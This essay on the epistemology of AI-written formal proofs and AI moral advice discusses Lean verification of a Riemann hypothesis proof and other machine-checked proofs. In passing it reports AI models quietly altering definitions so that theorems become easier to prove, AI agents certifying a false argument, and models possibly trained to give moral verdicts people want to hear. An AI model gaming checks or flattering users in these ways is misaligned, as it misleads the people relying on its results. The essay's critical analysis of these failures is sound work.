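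Some see no fundamental difference between checking a proof by machine and checking it by hand, because a person and a computer can follow the same algorithm. People still have to trust the hardware, but engineers would need to verify only one device with a simple specification.

Burge's argument applies to Appel and Haken's original programs. Arkoudas and Bringsjord's argument covers fewer cases because it requires a complete proof to check, but it depends much less on giving machines the benefit of the doubt. Arkoudas and Bringsjord also hold that a check establishes only that the conclusion follows from the premises. Whether people know the premises is a separate question. They think that in mathematics people often do, because the axioms of arithmetic, for example, can be known by direct insight.

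### Duede and Davey: opaque networks and transparent checkers

Duede and Davey accept Burge's argument about Appel and Haken, and ask whether it also works for modern AI. They think the argument depended on the program being transparent in two ways, which they take from Creel's account of computer systems. People understood the procedure that the program followed, and they could see how its code carried out that procedure. A neural network has neither kind of transparency. Its behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical settings that it acquires in training. Students can program the training method as an exercise, but in general people cannot say what procedure the trained network follows.

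Suppose mathematicians train a network to recognize four-colourable graphs. It makes no mistakes on the test examples, and then classifies all the graphs in Appel and Haken's proof as four-colourable. Its record gives them strong inductive grounds for believing this, but no a priori warrant, because they cannot say that the network has done their reasoning for them.

Burge discussed a human version of this case, much like Tymoczko's Simon, in which a mathematical genius gives explanations so opaque that nobody understands her reasoning. Others can have an inductive warrant for believing her if her record is good enough. Duede and Davey add that belief based on her record would not amount to mathematical knowledge.

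Opacity matters less when people can check the result. Researchers used a language model to find a cap set, which is a set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. It had 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest previously known had 496. Nobody could follow how the model arrived at its suggestions, but mathematicians could check the set itself, so Duede and Davey count the result as a priori knowledge.

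That leaves proofs which an AI has produced and which are too long for anyone to check. Duede and Davey's solution goes as follows:

1. The AI writes out the whole proof in a standard logical form and stores it.
2. People write a program to check that the proof starts from genuine axioms and that each step follows by an accepted rule.
3. This checker is transparent. At any moment they could in principle say, for example, that it is checking step 15,435 and confirming that "B" follows there from "A" and "if A then B".
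4. The checker finds no errors. By Burge's argument, they are entitled a priori to believe that a correct proof exists.
5. If a correct proof exists, the theorem is true, so they know the theorem a priori.

If an AI produces a proof that people can check, its opacity does not matter, because nobody has to take its word. If it claims to have proved a theorem but cannot produce the proof, people have only inductive grounds for believing it.

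Duede and Davey seem to be right that the checker supplies the warrant, though step 4 has the same problems as Burge's argument. Their picture is also idealized, because most people who trust Lean have never read its kernel and rely on the testimony of those who have.

Tanswell and Berg (2025) are more pessimistic about checking. They argue that language models' proofs lack proper mathematical justification because the models do not work with the same concepts as human mathematicians. They also think these proofs are harder to check than human ones, and conclude that checking cannot supply the missing justification. But that conclusion does not follow from the difficulty alone. If somebody verifies every step, it hardly matters who or what wrote the steps. Their argument is a good reason to worry about a tired referee reading a fluent AI proof, but a much weaker reason to worry about a kernel,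 which is not affected by fatigue or fluent prose.

### Extending entitlement to moral claims

Suppose an AI tells a woman that eating farmed fish is wrong, and she cannot follow its reasoning. Burge's principle entitles her to believe this only if she understands the claim, it comes from a source aimed at truth, and she has no stronger reasons against it. If Duede and Davey are right, something transparent must also check the result, because the AI is opaque.

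The first condition usually holds. The woman knows what it means to say that eating farmed fish is wrong. She might not understand an AI that invented a new moral concept and drew conclusions from it, but the AI could try to explain the concept to her. Tanswell and Berg's point about concepts suggests a less obvious risk. If the AI means something different by "wrong" than she does, she may believe something that it never claimed. Mathematicians can reduce this risk by looking up a formal definition, but "wrong" has no agreed definition.

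The AI can be aimed at moral truth only if there are moral truths, and even then it is disputed whether it is. Someone might argue that it has learned from a great deal of human moral reasoning and now extends that reasoning, much as Appel and Haken's computer extended theirs. But developers also train language models on people's ratings of their answers, which may teach a model to give the moral verdicts people like to hear. Nobody can say what procedure the model follows, so nobody can be sure which description fits it better.

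The third condition fails for many of the claims that matter most. The woman may have eaten fish all her life and seen nothing wrong with it, and thoughtful people who know the facts disagree about whether it is wrong. AI systems still make confident mistakes, and may change their verdicts when someone rewords the question. These are all reasons for doubt, though it is hard to say when together they outweigh the AI's word. Some philosophers would add that people should not take moral claims on trust at all. But nobody had ever found a map that needed five colours, so the four-colour theorem faced no competing evidence. The condition is more likely to hold for a moral question on which the woman has no opinion and the AI's answers are stable.

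The fourth condition holds only for part of the AI's reasoning. If the AI wrote its argument as a formal proof, a proof assistant could check that the conclusion follows from the premises. This is usually enough in mathematics, because nearly all theorems rest on the same few axioms, which most mathematicians accept. A moral argument would need premises such as "it is wrong to cause severe pain for a minor pleasure", and people disagree about those premises. Duede and Davey leave open whether transparent checks could play the same role in science as in mathematics. In ethics, the hospital committee with its ventilator rules comes closest to meeting the condition, because its members supplied the standard themselves.

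In mathematics the check also makes the second condition much less important, because a proof assistant should reject a bad proof whether the AI was trying to find the truth or to please its users. If the premises of the argument about fish are in dispute, checking the logic cannot protect the woman in this way. She would have to rely on the AI's record, as people do with Burge's genius.

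## Formal checking: what a proof assistant certifies and what it leaves open

Checkers like the one Duede and Davey describe already exist, and the best known is Lean's kernel. In November 2026 it gave mathematicians a reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis before any of them could explain the proof. The strength of that reason depends on what the kernel checks and what people still have to check themselves.

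### From a Lean file to a verdict

Slides by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, use as an example the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. The proof takes one line on paper. If n = 2k + 1, then n × n = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which is also one more than twice a whole number.

A Lean file for this theorem starts by defining n as odd if there is some k with n = 2k + 1. It then states the theorem, that for every n, if n is odd, so is n × n. The proof comes last, and people usually write it as a series of commands called tactics, such as "take the k that the assumption supplies" or "finish this by algebra". After each tactic, Lean displays what is left to prove.

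When someone runs the file, three things happen:

1. A large program called the elaborator carries out the tactics and produces a proof term, which is the whole proof in Lean's small core language. Here the proof term is a function. Its input is a number n together with evidence that n is odd, namely some k and a proof that n = 2k + 1. Its output is evidence that n × n is odd, namely the number 2k² + 2k and a proof that n × n is one more than twice that number.
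2. The kernel works out which statement the proof term proves. It has a fixed rule for each way of building a term. One rule, for example, is that a function from proofs of A to proofs of B, applied to a proof of A, gives a proof of B.
3. The kernel compares this statement with the one in the file. If they match, it accepts the theorem, and later proofs can use it.

Suppose a bug in the algebra tactic makes it supply 2k² + k instead of 2k² + 2k. The proof term would then need a proof of a false equation, so the kernel would reject it. The author might lose an afternoon to the bug, but it would not lead her to believe anything false.

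This is why the kernel can be small while everything around it is huge. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, and the kernel only has to check. Similarly, it can take years to find the two primes whose product is some 300-digit number, but a laptop can multiply them in an instant. A longer proof takes the kernel more time but needs no new rules. According to de Moura's slides, mathematicians have written more than 50,000 lines of extensions to Lean. A fault in these might produce a bad proof term, but the term would still have to pass the kernel's check before Lean accepted the theorem.

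The verifier must check a proof written by an AI, just as it must check one produced by the algebra tactic. De Moura mentions Alexeev and Mixon, who settled a problem for which the mathematician Paul Erdős had offered $1,000. ChatGPT wrote their Lean proof. De Moura comments that without the verifier, "an AI said so" is not mathematics.

This certainty requires longer proofs. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, defines the de Bruijn factor as the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human proof. The blog suggests that the factor is probably very large in that field, which would explain why people have formalized so few of its theorems. But length matters much less when an AI writes the proof.

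### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function turns one complex number into another. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected its zeros, the inputs where its value is 0, with the way prime numbers are spread out. Some zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and mathematicians understand these well. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the others have real part 1/2, so they lie on a single line in the complex plane. If he was right, the number of primes below any large number stays about as close as it can to mathematicians' best estimates.

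Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released his proof on 20 November 2026. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that he began in earnest on 6 October and made the main breakthrough on 15 November. A day later he had a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. He posted a four-page note on his website, rather than a paper, with a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

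In the note, Alpöge says he steered the work towards combining two ideas, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude suggested studying the primes up to X with a chain of about √X theta lifts, which turn functions of one kind into functions of another. Alpöge expects this to astonish other mathematicians.

He admits that the argument uses methods from outside his field that he does not yet understand well enough. He regards the formal proof as only a step, and intends to understand the argument, simplify it and write it up properly. Brian Conrad, a Stanford mathematician, thought this work should have come first and called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

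Many news outlets reported that a written version of the proof ran to 250,000 pages. Alpöge has since said this was a joke and apologized for the confusion. Business Standard reports that he also told his critics the Lean code "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

### How people checked it

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena blog, published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions in their joint statement of 21 November, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints.

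Buzzard's first question is whether the formal statement is the right one. Alpöge used the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib rather than writing his own. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that put it there. The statement takes one line. For every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib supplies one.

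A single line is easy to read, but this one mentions the zeta function, which depends on many earlier definitions. Experts can check these definitions by reading them, and according to the joint statement, experts in Lean and number theory have done so carefully. Another check is whether known results follow from the definitions. Loeffler and Stoll's project used its definitions of closely related functions to prove Dirichlet's theorem about primes, which would have been difficult if those definitions had been badly wrong.

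Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who published the most detailed record of the checks, also tested whether the proof would yield another statement equivalent to the hypothesis. Such a test can help outsiders. For example, Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when, for every whole number n, the divisors of n add up to at most H + e^H × log H, where H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. Someone who saw this inequality derived in Lean would not need to judge whether Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly.

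Dozens of people reported that the code compiled, meaning that Lean processed every file without an error. They all obtained the same export file, a plain copy of the raw proof.

Buzzard also asks whether the code proves that particular statement and not one that only looks like it. The communities put Mathlib's statement in its own file, and two separate programs found that it matched the theorem at the end of Alpöge's library.

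The last question is whether the proof exploits a flaw in Lean. Sutherland and others ran several checkers written by different people, some in different programming languages. According to HeadTopics, the checker nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took just over three. A third, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five of the files but accepted them when rerun with a higher limit. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

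The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that Sutherland's own run of the official kernel on the complete export was still going on 22 November. Others may have finished sooner, so this does not contradict the statement, but it suggests that "full confidence" was declared shortly before the last checks on his list were finished.

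Mathematicians differed slightly in how sure they were of the proof. Before the checks were complete, James Maynard said he was "98 or 99 percent certain". Sutherland later told Scientific American that the chance of something odd in the proof was "approximately zero", according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. It probably helped that, as Understanding AI notes, mathematicians had widely assumed the hypothesis for decades. They had no belief to give up, as with the four-colour theorem. If the same 17 million lines had reached the opposite conclusion, people would surely have looked much harder for a bug.

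### Shorter versions, and the prize

On 25 November Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published two shorter versions of the 17-million-line proof, one of about 300,000 lines meant for readers and one of about 76,000 lines meant to be as short as possible. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that both prove the same results as the original, and that the mathematician Michael Rubinstein finished checking the shorter one the next day. The cuts were possible partly because the kernel made them safe. If someone deletes a part that the proof needs, the kernel rejects what is left.

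Explanations written for people are taking longer. Rubinstein has written a 265-page account with the help of three AI systems, but several intermediate results still lack proofs that a mathematician could easily follow. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two longer expositions, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI also wrote much of these, and nobody has yet independently reviewed them in full.

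The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis. Before it considers an award, it requires publication in a suitable outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement one "of historic significance" but said that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize.

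The two-year rule presumably exists because errors in long proofs can take years to find. That reason is weaker now, though mathematicians may well want the time to understand what Claude did.

### What checking is like without a kernel

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, a rival proof appeared. Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on it for nearly 12 years without using AI. The 940-page draft aimed at a more general result than Alpöge's. Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, had been reading it for months. The two had planned to spend another year on it and show it to more specialists before releasing it.

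Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that the draft then appeared on the blog of Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had spotted with the help of AI models. He declined to say whether the strategy was correct. On page 522, Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie.

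Conrad thought the argument was credible and had no major gaps, but Masullo himself said the paper was in no way fit for submission. Both know the manuscript well, and no one else can quickly decide between their judgments. A reader has to weigh Conrad's expertise, his closeness to the author and the complaints of strangers.

In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about stacking spheres. The proof relied heavily on computer calculations. A panel of twelve referees worked on it for four years and declared themselves 99% sure that it was correct. Hales was not satisfied, and in January 2003 he announced a project to produce a formal proof, which was completed in August 2014.

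After four years of work, twelve experts were about as confident in Hales's proof as Maynard was in Alpöge's on the day it came out. These are rough numbers that people gave to journalists and editors, so they shouldn't be relied on heavily. Still, it is striking that Maynard was so confident in a proof he had not read.

### What people still have to trust

A proof assistant's kernel checks whether a statement follows from certain axioms by certain rules. A successful check gives someone good reason to believe a theorem only if several other things are also right. Together with the kernel, these make up the trusted base.

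An author could add the Riemann hypothesis to a Lean file as an axiom and then prove it in one line, and the kernel would accept the proof. This is easy to catch, because Lean has a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on. A normal proof depends on at most three. One lets people treat two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another lets them choose an object of some kind if they know that one exists. The third lets them group objects together and treat them as the same. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depends on the same three.

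A proof may list extra axioms for legitimate reasons. On 29 November a group called Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to a wider class of zeta functions. Root.cz reports that its formal proof passes the checks but depends on three outside axioms, which the group declares. These are meant to represent theorems already published by other mathematicians. Someone still has to compare each axiom with the published theorem, and if one is even slightly stronger than its theorem, the new result may be worthless.

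The formal statement must also match the intended theorem. According to Off the Kuff, Maynard warned when Alpöge's proof came out that people need to take some care that Lean has verified the theorem they have in mind. Understanding AI went too far in writing that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. Even if every checker worked perfectly, an error in Mathlib's definition of the zeta function would mean that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Such an error is very unlikely, though not because of the checkers.

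The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case in this respect, because its statement is short and others had already written it down. The Navier–Stokes problem is harder. It is roughly the question of whether a smooth solution to the equations for fluid flow always stays smooth. The Clay Institute's official description gives four precise statements, and a proof of any one would qualify for the prize. Whoever writes a formal proof has to choose one and translate every idea in it correctly.

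OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026, with a Lean proof of several hundred thousand lines. In an interview in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura says that members of the Lean community checked the proof with programs they had built themselves, and that it passed. The magazine adds that mathematicians still disagree about whether the proof answers the original question. Running the checkers again will not settle this, because they do not compare the formal statement with the original question. People have to compare the formal statement with the official description themselves.

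Moral claims would be much harder to translate. The hospital committee wants rules that never move a patient down the list for a ventilator because of a disability alone. A programmer might translate this as a requirement that two patients get the same place on the list if they differ only in whether the "disabled" box is ticked. Suppose the rules also rank patients by how many years they are likely to live. Some disabilities shorten life, so some patients would drop down the list because of their disability. The rules would still pass the test, because it changes only the box and leaves life expectancy the same. The committee might be content with that or horrified by it, but it would have to look at the translation to find out what had been tested.

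The checker could also be wrong. Lean's kernel has had errors, which is one reason people run independent checkers on important proofs. Two related checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. A proof that a checker is reliable therefore has to assume something beyond the checker's own rules. People also have to trust the compiler and the hardware, as they do whenever they use a computer.

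The remaining danger is that something gets around the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an example that affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. The kernel normally works through calculations itself, but for long ones authors can have Lean compile the calculation into fast machine code, run it and add the answer as an axiom. Trail of Bits found a text-handling function that gave one answer by its official definition and a different answer in compiled form. Any statement can be proved from such a contradiction, and Lean displayed a tick beside a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem.

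The kernel had correctly checked a proof that relied on a false axiom, which appeared as a fourth entry on the list. Lean's developers fixed the fault within five days. An author who uses the shortcut is in roughly the position of Appel and Haken in 1976, relying on a compiled program whose steps the kernel has not checked. This may be reasonable, but the resulting proof is less secure than one the kernel has checked in full.

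Authors can also try to cheat, because a Lean file is a program and a malicious one might interfere with the process that checks it. In the Lean community's Zulip chat archive (2025), Violeta Hernández recalls that someone proposed a blockchain system for verified Lean proofs and that other users immediately found ways to cheat it. She was confident about the proofs in Mathlib, which people have scrutinized, but disappointed that Lean could not offer the same guarantee against a dishonest author. For the Riemann hypothesis, the communities dealt with this by running the checkers on the export file, which contains the proof but no executable code.

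These problems give little reason to doubt Alpöge's proof, since people checked for each of them and found nothing. But someone who has only heard that a theorem "passed Lean" does not know whether anyone checked for them, so she would do better to ask Buzzard's four questions.

### The features that carry the trust

Mathematicians seem to have accepted the Riemann hypothesis mainly because of four features of the checking. They did not accept it because they trust Claude, and Alpöge's reputation cannot have mattered much either, since he told everyone that he did not fully understand the proof.

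The rules were fixed in advance, so nobody could adjust them to suit the proof, and no step depended on whether a referee found it persuasive. But Masullo's readers have to judge whether a gap in his draft is a detail he could easily fill or a hole in the argument.

The proof used only axioms that nearly all mathematicians already accept. With other axioms, it would have shown only that the hypothesis is true if those axioms are. Axiom Math's extension is still conditional in this way until someone confirms that its extra axioms match the published theorems.

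The check was public and easy to run. Sutherland needed a powerful computer but not Alpöge's permission, and dozens of people with no stake in Anthropic's success compiled the library within a day. If only the owner of a proof can check it, everyone else has to take the owner's word for it, as the Martian mathematicians had to take the word of their colleague Simon, a genius.

Finally, the kernel would have applied the same rules to each step even if Claude had been careless or dishonest, so accepting the verdict did not require trusting whoever wrote the proof. This feature matters most to the argument from computer proofs, because people have more reason to worry about bad motives in an AI than in a calculator.

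## Doubt: experts who asked a machine to check their own proofs

A proof assistant's kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so it can also catch the mistakes of very good mathematicians. Some have used one for this reason, after convincing themselves, and usually some colleagues, that they were right.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the familiar pyramid of oranges on a fruit stall, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, explain the strategy of Hales and Ferguson's 1998 proof in the version that they later formalized:

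1. Suppose that some arrangement is denser. Then there is a counterexample made of one central ball and at most 15 balls close around it.
2. If the balls have radius 1, a neighbour that touches the central ball has its centre 2 units away. Give it a score of 1, and let the score fall steadily to 0 at a distance of 2.52. In a counterexample, the neighbours' scores add up to more than 12.
3. Each such cluster corresponds to a network of points and lines of a restricted kind. A computer lists every network of that kind, and there are 18,762 on the list.
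4. For each network, a computer shows that the conditions on the cluster contradict each other, so the cluster cannot exist.

The referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* checked many specific claims in the original proof and found every one essentially correct, but the proof had too many steps for people to check them all reliably. The referees ended up 99% sure of it, and the full proof came out in 2006 without their complete certification. They had no objection to its strategy, but they couldn't rule out a mistake in a step nobody had checked.

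Hales's project to remove this doubt was called Flyspeck. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes a plan to divide the work among three proof assistants, but the team used two. Isabelle checked the list of networks, and HOL Light checked everything else, including the ordinary mathematical text. The main argument took about five hours to run. Nearly a thousand inequalities took another 5,000 processor-hours, because HOL Light proved every calculation instead of relying on the computer's built-in arithmetic. A second run at Radboud University gave identical results.

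To join these pieces, the team translated Isabelle's result into HOL Light, where it appears as an assumption. They also used a modified HOL Light to collect the inequalities from separate runs. This version accepted a theorem without its proof if a digital fingerprint showed that another run had proved exactly that theorem. I see no reason to think anything went wrong, but people had to join the pieces correctly, and no single kernel checked the whole proof.

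Formalizing the proof revealed hundreds of small errors. The most serious error found was in the main estimate, the hardest part of the original text, and Hales and his collaborators had to repair it. The program that listed the networks also had a bug. The original calculation never triggered it, but it caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two networks. Any missing network is a possible counterexample that the proof has not ruled out.

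None of this disproved the theorem, so the referees' 99% certainty was reasonable. But Hales and his colleagues had rewritten the proof to make it easier to formalize, and they say they cannot vouch for the original. The machine check removed the doubt about Kepler's claim but did not settle whether the 1998 argument was free of errors. The team published its official account in *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* in 2017.

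Few mathematicians could spend 20 work-years checking a proof they doubted, but formal checking now takes less work. Hales reports that in March 2026 the company Math Inc. announced an AI-written formal proof of the sphere-packing theorem in 24 dimensions. The proof was about 500,000 lines long, roughly the length of Flyspeck.

### Voevodsky's mistake

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, published a result with Michael Kapranov in 1990 about what *Univalent Foundations* (Voevodsky, 2014) calls "higher dimensional" mathematical objects. According to Nautilus, Carlos Simpson published a paper in 1998 indicating that the result might be mistaken. Voevodsky went through the details for years and remained convinced that he was right. He found the error only in the autumn of 2013, and then called the result "plainly wrong".

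For 15 years, then, anyone who wanted to use the result had to choose between Simpson's word and that of a much more famous mathematician, who had checked the proof and sincerely believed it. He was wrong, and the disagreement ended once he found the error.

The Institute for Advanced Study's *Univalent Foundations* reports Voevodsky's estimate that a mathematician's work is 5% creative insight and 95% self-verification, and that more original insights need more verification. He started a project there to develop new foundations for mathematics that would let people verify their work by computer. By March 2014 he was doing his own mathematics with a proof assistant, and said that he no longer had to worry all the time about mistakes in his arguments.

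### Scholze's lingering doubts

Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, wanted to check a theorem that nobody had objected to. He and Dustin Clausen were developing condensed mathematics, which is meant to replace topological spaces, the standard framework for describing continuity. The theorem would show that condensed mathematics also works for analysis with the real numbers, and without it the larger claim would fail.

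In *Liquid tensor experiment*, Scholze gave several reasons for being uneasy about the proof. He had spent much of 2019 obsessed with it, and he thought nobody else had dared to look at the details. Study groups around the world had worked through the theory but stopped before this proof. Others would use the theorem without reading its proof, so a mistake might never be found.

He also knew that he could be "very persuasive even with wrong arguments". He had twice received full marks for a wrong solution in selection exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Later, some top mathematicians accepted his proof of a well-known conjecture, and it turned out to contain a fatal mistake. For a theorem this important, he wrote, "being 99.9% sure is not enough".

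*The Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2020) quotes Scholze on why the proof was so hard to check. The author must choose a hierarchy of constants in exactly the right order. The central statement has six alternating phrases of the form "for every …" and "there is …", and Scholze thought it might be the most logically involved statement he had ever proved. Unlike a kernel, people easily lose track of an argument like this.

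Johan Commelin, who led the formalization, worried instead that he might spend two years checking the proof, only for everyone to reply that they already knew the theorem because Scholze had proved it (Quanta Magazine, 2021). People were relying on Scholze's reputation, although nobody had checked the proof. Commelin therefore asked Scholze to say publicly that the work mattered, and Scholze published his challenge in December 2020.

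The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) announced that the work was finished on 14 July 2022. According to de Moura, the team made only minor corrections and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze learned that his theorem was true and that its proof could be simpler. He had said beforehand that success would be a strong signal that computers could verify current research in very abstract mathematics.

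### Checking an argument from someone else's field

De Dios Pont, Liehr and colleagues (2026) had a newer reason for doubt, because an AI had helped with their argument. Their paper, *Banach lattices and phase retrieval*, studies how to recover a signal from measurements that record its strength but lose its phase, as happens when X-rays pass through a crystal. They suspected that the solution to one of their problems would come from topology, but none of them was an expert in it. They worked out a counterexample with GPT 5.4 and, because they did not trust themselves to judge the argument, had AI write a formal proof. Once Lean had accepted it, they had "complete confidence".

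The experts had good reason to be careful. In another case, five AI agents independently certified essentially the same argument, and it was completely wrong. The experts have also seen proofs that looked correct until someone found a subtle error in a single line.

Their own work shifted from the proof to the theorem's formal statement. The first version was so complicated that probably only a Lean expert could have understood it, so they spent a lot of time finding a simpler one. They also checked the definitions closely, because AI models often change a definition slightly in a way that makes the theorem much easier to prove. They wrote that formalization "merely shifts the burden of trust" from proofs to statements and definitions.

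### The abc conjecture

Machine checking has not yet helped in one famous case, the abc conjecture. It concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. The conjecture is that c is rarely much bigger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 1 + 8 = 9, the primes are 2 and 3, so the product is 6, which is less than 9. More precisely, for any power greater than 1, only finitely many such triples have c bigger than the product raised to that power.

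Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018) explains that certain forms of the conjecture would give a new proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University announced a proof of the conjecture that used his own large theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory. In 2018 Scholze and Jakob Stix argued that the proof had a gap in the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 in Mochizuki's third paper. Mochizuki has never accepted their objection.

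Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that most of the field regards the conjecture as open and the theory as flawed, and that hardly any expert will now comment. The mathematician Kirti Joshi holds that every assertion in Scholze and Stix's report is false, but that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete and his own work supplies what is missing.

Two groups are now trying to formalize the theory. In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) says its logic is simple and he wants Lean mainly as a means of communication. He describes a vicious circle in which mathematicians will not study the theory until they are confident it is correct, and cannot become confident without studying it. He says his group's code records the logic of the final portion in a way that nobody can deny. But the code is still a skeleton that he does not consider ready for the public. It also starts from an intermediate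 statement between the theorem and the corollary, so even a successful check would leave open whether the theory establishes that statement.

The other group is Project LANA, at the ZEN Mathematics Center in Japan. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) summarizes the project's interim report of July 2026. Many members still could not see how to get from the theorem to the corollary. In particular, they could not tell from Mochizuki's papers why two calculations that he treats as "tautologically equivalent" are equivalent. The project is suspending judgment because there might be a real gap, or its members might not understand the argument.

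A complete formal proof would settle the matter. The conjecture is short and everyone agrees on what it means, so people could accept the proof without first agreeing about the theory. But to write the disputed step in Lean, somebody has to state exactly what it is, which readers have been unable to work out. If LANA gives up, Mochizuki can say that its members misunderstood him.

### Doubts about steps and doubts about premises

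Hales, Scholze and the phase-retrieval group accepted the axioms they used but worried that one step among thousands did not follow from the ones before. Such an error can be tiny. Xena reports that three of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 failed because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

Doubts about moral arguments are usually different. Suppose an AI gives a woman this argument:

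1. It is wrong to cause severe pain for the sake of a minor pleasure.
2. Fish farming causes fish severe pain.
3. The pleasure of eating farmed fish is minor.
4. So it is wrong to buy farmed fish.

If somebody translated this into Lean, the kernel would reject it, because premise 1 is about causing pain, the conclusion is about buying fish, and nothing connects the two. The AI could repair the argument by adding the premise that anyone who buys farmed fish causes the pain of farming it for the pleasure of eating it. The argument would then pass, but the woman might well doubt the new premise, since a farm probably won't raise fewer fish because one shopper chose beans. The machine has shown her that the conclusion follows from the premises, and that she was being asked to accept one she hadn't noticed.

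She might also doubt premise 1. A tattooist causes severe pain for what may be a minor pleasure, and most people think this is fine because the customer has agreed. The AI could restrict the premise to creatures that have not agreed, add a premise that fish have not, and run the check again. But she relied on her own moral judgment, not the kernel, to count tattooing as a counterexample, and a stubborn defender of the original premise could reply that tattooing is wrong too. He would be in a stronger position than Voevodsky was in 2013, because he would not have contradicted himself.

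Whether fish feel severe pain is a question for biologists. The phrase "minor pleasure" raises another doubt about whether the argument describes the case fairly. The phrase may be accurate for someone choosing between two dishes in a restaurant, but it leaves out a lot if the fish is the cheapest protein a family can buy, or the centre of a meal they have shared every Christmas for fifty years. The woman could accept every principle in the argument and still reject it for this reason. The formal version would replace the phrase with a symbol, and the proof would pass the check whether or not "minor pleasure" accurately described her dinner.

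Mathematicians sometimes doubt premises too. De Dios Pont and colleagues describe an AI's proof of a major conjecture in which all the reasoning was correct, but which relied on a published result whose own proof had a gap. Because that result was supposed to be a theorem, they could settle their doubt by reading its proof. If a proof relies on other theorems, people can check those in turn, until they reach axioms that nearly all mathematicians accept. But someone who asks why premise 1 is true gets further moral claims that people also disagree about, perhaps that pain is bad whoever feels it, or that pleasure cannot make up for a victim's suffering.

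A checker can still be useful in ethics. If the woman is sure of her premises and the AI's argument from them is a thousand steps long, her remaining doubt is much like Scholze's, and a kernel would address it far better than asking five more AIs. But a long moral argument would probably need many premises like the one about buying fish. Suppose it needs 500, and she is 99.9% sure of each. If her doubts are independent, the chance that all 500 are true is only about 61%, even if every step is valid.

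## Understanding: whether a theorem is known if nobody grasps why it is true

A student can know that the square root of 2 is irrational without understanding why, because she read it in a textbook whose author does understand. When the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody understood why the hypothesis was true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, whose four questions the communities had used: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

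Buzzard assumes in his remark that the theorem is true. Some people think nobody is entitled to assume this until somebody understands the proof, while others think only that mathematicians still have work to do.

### Two theses

These views are easy to confuse, so it helps to state them exactly:

- **The knowledge thesis:** nobody knows that a theorem is true unless somebody understands why it is true.
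- **The goal thesis:** people can know that a theorem is true when nobody understands why, but mathematics has not reached its goal with that theorem until somebody does.

The goal thesis and the knowledge thesis both use "understand why" in Hills's sense, so someone who understands why a theorem is true can explain the reasons in her own words and apply them to new cases. The argument from computer proofs is compatible with the goal thesis, because the argument concerns only whether to believe a theorem. The knowledge thesis threatens the argument, because people who cannot know a theorem should perhaps not build on it either.

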